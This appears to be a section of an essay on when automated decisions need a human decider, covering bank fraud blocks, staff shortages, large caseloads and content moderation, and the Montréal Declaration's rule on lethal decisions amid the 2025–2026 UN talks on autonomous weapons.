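A suspicious bank payment is also urgent, but software can block it temporarily. Suppose a customer sends £2,000 to an account she has never paid before, and the bank's software puts the chance of fraud at 30 per cent. A thief could move the money on within minutes, so no employee can examine the payment first. Letting it through costs £600 on average (0.30 × £2,000). Blocking it does harm only if the payment is honest. If a wrongful block costs the customer £100 a day, the average cost is £70 a day, because the payment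 is 70 per cent likely to be honest. The block is worthwhile at first, but after about nine days it has cost more than it saved (600 ÷ 70 ≈ 8.6).

In general, if *p* is the chance of fraud, *L* the amount at stake and *c* the daily cost of a wrongful block, the block stops paying after:

*p* × *L* ÷ ((1 − *p*) × *c*) days

| Chance of fraud | Amount at stake | Daily cost of a wrongful block | Block stops paying after |
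|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £2,000 | £100 | 8.6 days |
| 30% | £2,000 | £500 | 1.7 days |
| 5% | £2,000 | £100 | 1.1 days |
| 30% | £200 | £100 | 0.9 days |

A bank can justify only a short block on a payment if the evidence is weak, the payment is small, or the customer needs the money to arrive today. The bank often won't know that the payment is urgent until it asks her.

Nine days is also a poor target for the bank in the first example. The delay costs £70 on average if an employee rings the customer and learns the truth on the first day, but £560 if she rings on the eighth, which makes the block almost pointless. A bank that knew it couldn't look at the payment for two weeks would do less harm by letting it through immediately.

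Banks may not see it that way. A bank that has to refund fraud victims loses the £600 if it lets a fraudulent payment through, while a delay harms the honest customer, so the bank has little reason to hurry. A fixed deadline would give it one. For example, the payment could go through at the end of the next working day unless an employee had decided to stop it.

Under the ICO's criteria, a later review doesn't make the block a human decision, and the block may be as significant as an account freeze. The bank should therefore tell the customer that software blocked her payment and let her object. An employee should make any lasting decision, such as cancelling the payment or closing the account.

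A temporary block can have a permanent effect that the bank didn't intend, though. If the £2,000 was the deposit on a flat and the seller accepts another buyer on Friday, the customer has already lost the flat when the bank lifts the block on Monday.

### Unavailability

Suppose a cargo ship is four days from port and a storm has knocked out its satellite link. A sailor has chest pain, and the ship's medical software recommends a clot-dissolving drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The ship's owner could hardly have arranged for a cardiologist to be on board. The first officer will have to rely on the software for most of the medical knowledge, but she may know that the sailor hit his head yesterday, which makes the drug much more dangerous. Even when no competent person is available, someone on the spot can supply facts that change the decision.

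A hospital with no radiologist on duty at weekends, or a delivery platform with nobody on duty at 3 a.m. to review a suspicious login, is in a different position because it can predict the absence. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. That is too many for an app with 80 couriers. But if ten such apps shared a team, each would pay half of one full-time salary, so a small organisation can use unavailability as an excuse only if it has no reasonable way to share staff.

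Some organisations create their own shortage of people competent to decide. A benefits agency that dismisses its experienced caseworkers because software has taken over their work can't later plead that nobody is competent to decide. Such a shortage can also develop without dismissals, if the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study did lose some of their skill after AI was introduced.

Even when there is a real shortage of people, an organisation still has to choose what its software does in the meantime. If a benefits agency's system flags a housing-benefit claim on a Friday night, it can refuse the claim or keep paying until a caseworker arrives on Monday. At £20 a day, three more days of payments to a fraudster would cost the agency £60, whereas an honest claimant whose payments stop might lose her flat. The agency chooses this default in advance, when it has plenty of time, so it can't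 use the shortage to excuse that choice.

### Scale

A large caseload does not by itself excuse an agency from having people make the decisions. Suppose an agency decides two million claims a year and each takes 12 minutes to read. Reading them all would take 400,000 hours, or 250 caseworkers at 1,600 hours a year each, and many national agencies already have that many. If software may approve claims, people need to read only those it would refuse. If that is one claim in ten, 25 caseworkers can do it.

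A large caseload is a poor excuse for leaving out a human decision, because organisations usually grow with their caseload. A lender with ten times as many applicants needs ten times as many reviewers, but it also has about ten times the income to pay them. It makes more sense to compare the cost of each review with what is at stake. At £30 an hour, 12 minutes of a caseworker's time costs £6. That is little to spend before refusing someone £500 a month in housing benefit, but far too much to spend on deciding whether to charge a shopper 40 pence more.

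A sudden surge in claims is a better excuse. When lockdowns put millions of people out of work within weeks in 2020, no agency could have trained enough caseworkers in time. The excuse no longer applies once the agency has had time to recruit. Until then, software can approve the straightforward claims so that those claimants don't have to wait for a caseworker.

Regulators appear to disagree about what an organisation should do when it can't look at every case. The Global Privacy Assembly accepts that meaningful human oversight may be impossible when decisions are made on "a scale and timeframe" that makes monitoring each one impracticable, and suggests alternatives such as analysing samples. The ICO doesn't accept spot checks as meaningful involvement in each decision.

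The ICO and the Assembly can both be right, because they address different questions. The ICO asks whether a person took part in a particular decision, and a spot check does nothing for claimants whose refusals nobody examined. The Assembly asks how to supervise a system when people can no longer decide every case, and sampling works well for that. If a manager examines 100 of 2,000 refusals and finds 12 wrong, roughly 240 of the 2,000 are probably wrong, and she should stop the system. The Assembly presents sampling as a substitute for meaningful oversight of each decision, so an organisation can't cite the Assembly's resolution to show that checking a sample makes every decision a human one.

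The Assembly mentions timeframe as well as scale, which narrows the exception. An organisation could hire enough people to review two million claims spread over a year, but no workforce could review two million card payments in an hour when each has to clear in seconds.

Large social-media platforms must act on many posts, some of them urgently. Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts a day. At two minutes each, checking them all before removal would take almost 4,200 moderators working eight-hour days, and a livestream of a killing would stay online while it waited for review. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore lets software remove posts, but it gives users the right to complain to the platform. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means". Most platforms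 with fewer than 50 employees are exempt.

The rule greatly reduces the work. If 3 per cent of users complain and each complaint takes ten minutes, the platform needs 625 moderators. But its wording is weaker than the Montréal clause's, because staff who supervise decisions don't necessarily make them. A platform might argue that software can draft every answer while a supervisor watches a dashboard, but it would then be hard to show that the answers weren't solely automated.

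Complaints also leave most mistakes uncorrected. If the software is wrong about 5 per cent of removals, it takes down 50,000 posts a day by mistake. If one in ten of those users complains and the moderators correct every error they see, 45,000 posts stay down. Moderators who checked a random sample of 1,000 removals would find about 50 errors, and the platform could then change the software's settings. The platform needs complaints to help individual users, and it also needs samples to help those who don't complain.

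Scale may excuse a platform from having a person read every post, but not from having a person decide whether to close an account permanently. A wedding photographer, for example, may get her clients through her account. If the platform permanently closes 5,000 accounts a day and a reviewer needs 12 minutes for each, 125 people working eight-hour days could decide every case. The software could hide the offending post immediately and leave the account open until a reviewer had looked at it.

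### The decision to kill

Principle 9 of the Montréal Declaration makes no exception for time or circumstance when the decision is to kill. Human beings must always make that decision, and nobody may transfer responsibility for it to an AI system. Killing may be treated differently from blocking a payment because it can't be undone, whereas a bank can block first, ask a person later and lift the block if necessary.

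States discuss the issue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked for three years on rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The draft definition in the group's *Rolling Text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

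That last point matters for the Declaration. An operator who sends a drone to attack any vehicle of a certain shape within ten square kilometres has made a decision, but she doesn't know whom the drone will kill, much like the benefits manager who adjusts the software's settings and never opens a file. Her decision determines more of the result if the area is small, the mission is short and only one kind of object can match the description.

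The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning those that target people and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons. The limit on objects addresses cases like a civilian bus that carries troops for a morning and then returns to its normal route. A weapon programmed to hit the bus might strike it when the passengers are civilians again, whereas a tank doesn't turn into a civilian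 vehicle.

### Incoming missiles

Missile defence is the hardest case for a rule that requires a human decision however little time there is. A missile that appears 20 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 67 seconds. If ten arrive together, an officer who decides on each one separately has less than seven seconds per missile. Navies therefore let software select and shoot at incoming missiles, and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) counts air-defence and anti-missile systems among autonomous weapons. If a ban covered all such weapons, sailors would die.

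The argument from speed defeats a total ban, but neither the Declaration nor the ICRC requires one. Shooting down a missile isn't a decision to kill, because nobody is on board, and the ICRC lists missiles first among acceptable targets. The argument doesn't support weapons that target people, because infantry soldiers rarely approach too fast for a human to decide whether to fire.

Software can mistake an aircraft for a missile. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery's system made this error, and the battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. According to the British inquiry, the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire, so they had little chance of making an informed decision even though the final decision was theirs. More reliable identification signals would have protected the crew better than requiring another person's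 approval.

The other difficulty is that tanks and warships have people inside. The ICRC's proposal would allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank, although this will probably kill its crew. The Declaration is stricter, because this is surely a decision to kill, which a person would have to make. Urgency is also a weaker excuse here, since there is usually time to ask a person when the tank is ten kilometres away.

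Armies also argue that a human can be unavailable, since an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. But as with the benefits agency on a Friday night, someone has already chosen what the system does when no human can be reached. A lost link doesn't make an attack unavoidable, because an army can program the drone to return or land when it loses contact. Armies resist such a rule partly because they would lose some military advantage.

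### The weapons talks of 2026

Most governments favour new rules on autonomous weapons. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on them by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, as recorded in its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The resolution, which can't bind states, called on the CCW's members to finish their draft elements with a view to future negotiations. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China abstained.

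On the same day, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of the command systems for nuclear weapons. That vote was closer, at 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, and France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. They may have objected to other parts of the text, so their votes don't prove that they oppose human control.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report includes a requirement of human judgement and control, but does not require a person to decide on each target. Governments were still far apart a few days later, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose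 what form that control takes, which would leave other states with no common standard to hold Russia to. The United States and India wanted the experts to continue their work. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions, and argued that without common rules, national interpretations would multiply and weaken the law. South Africa, Switzerland and Panama also wanted negotiations.

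Russia's claim about reducing harm is worth taking seriously, because a precise weapon could kill fewer bystanders than a frightened soldier. But armies would have to test the claim in conditions where people hide, surrender and carry things that look like guns. Even a low average error rate would still leave it unclear who is responsible for a particular death.

In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to an ICRC statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting them at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November, WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. But any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer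 Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

On 21 November, the parties gave experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which was only to formulate elements of an instrument, but a single government could still block a binding protocol in 2028.

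Supporters could take the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority can open treaty negotiations. Russia told the September meeting that moving to another forum would be counterproductive, and South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned against the move. A treaty made that way wouldn't need the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would bind them only if they joined.
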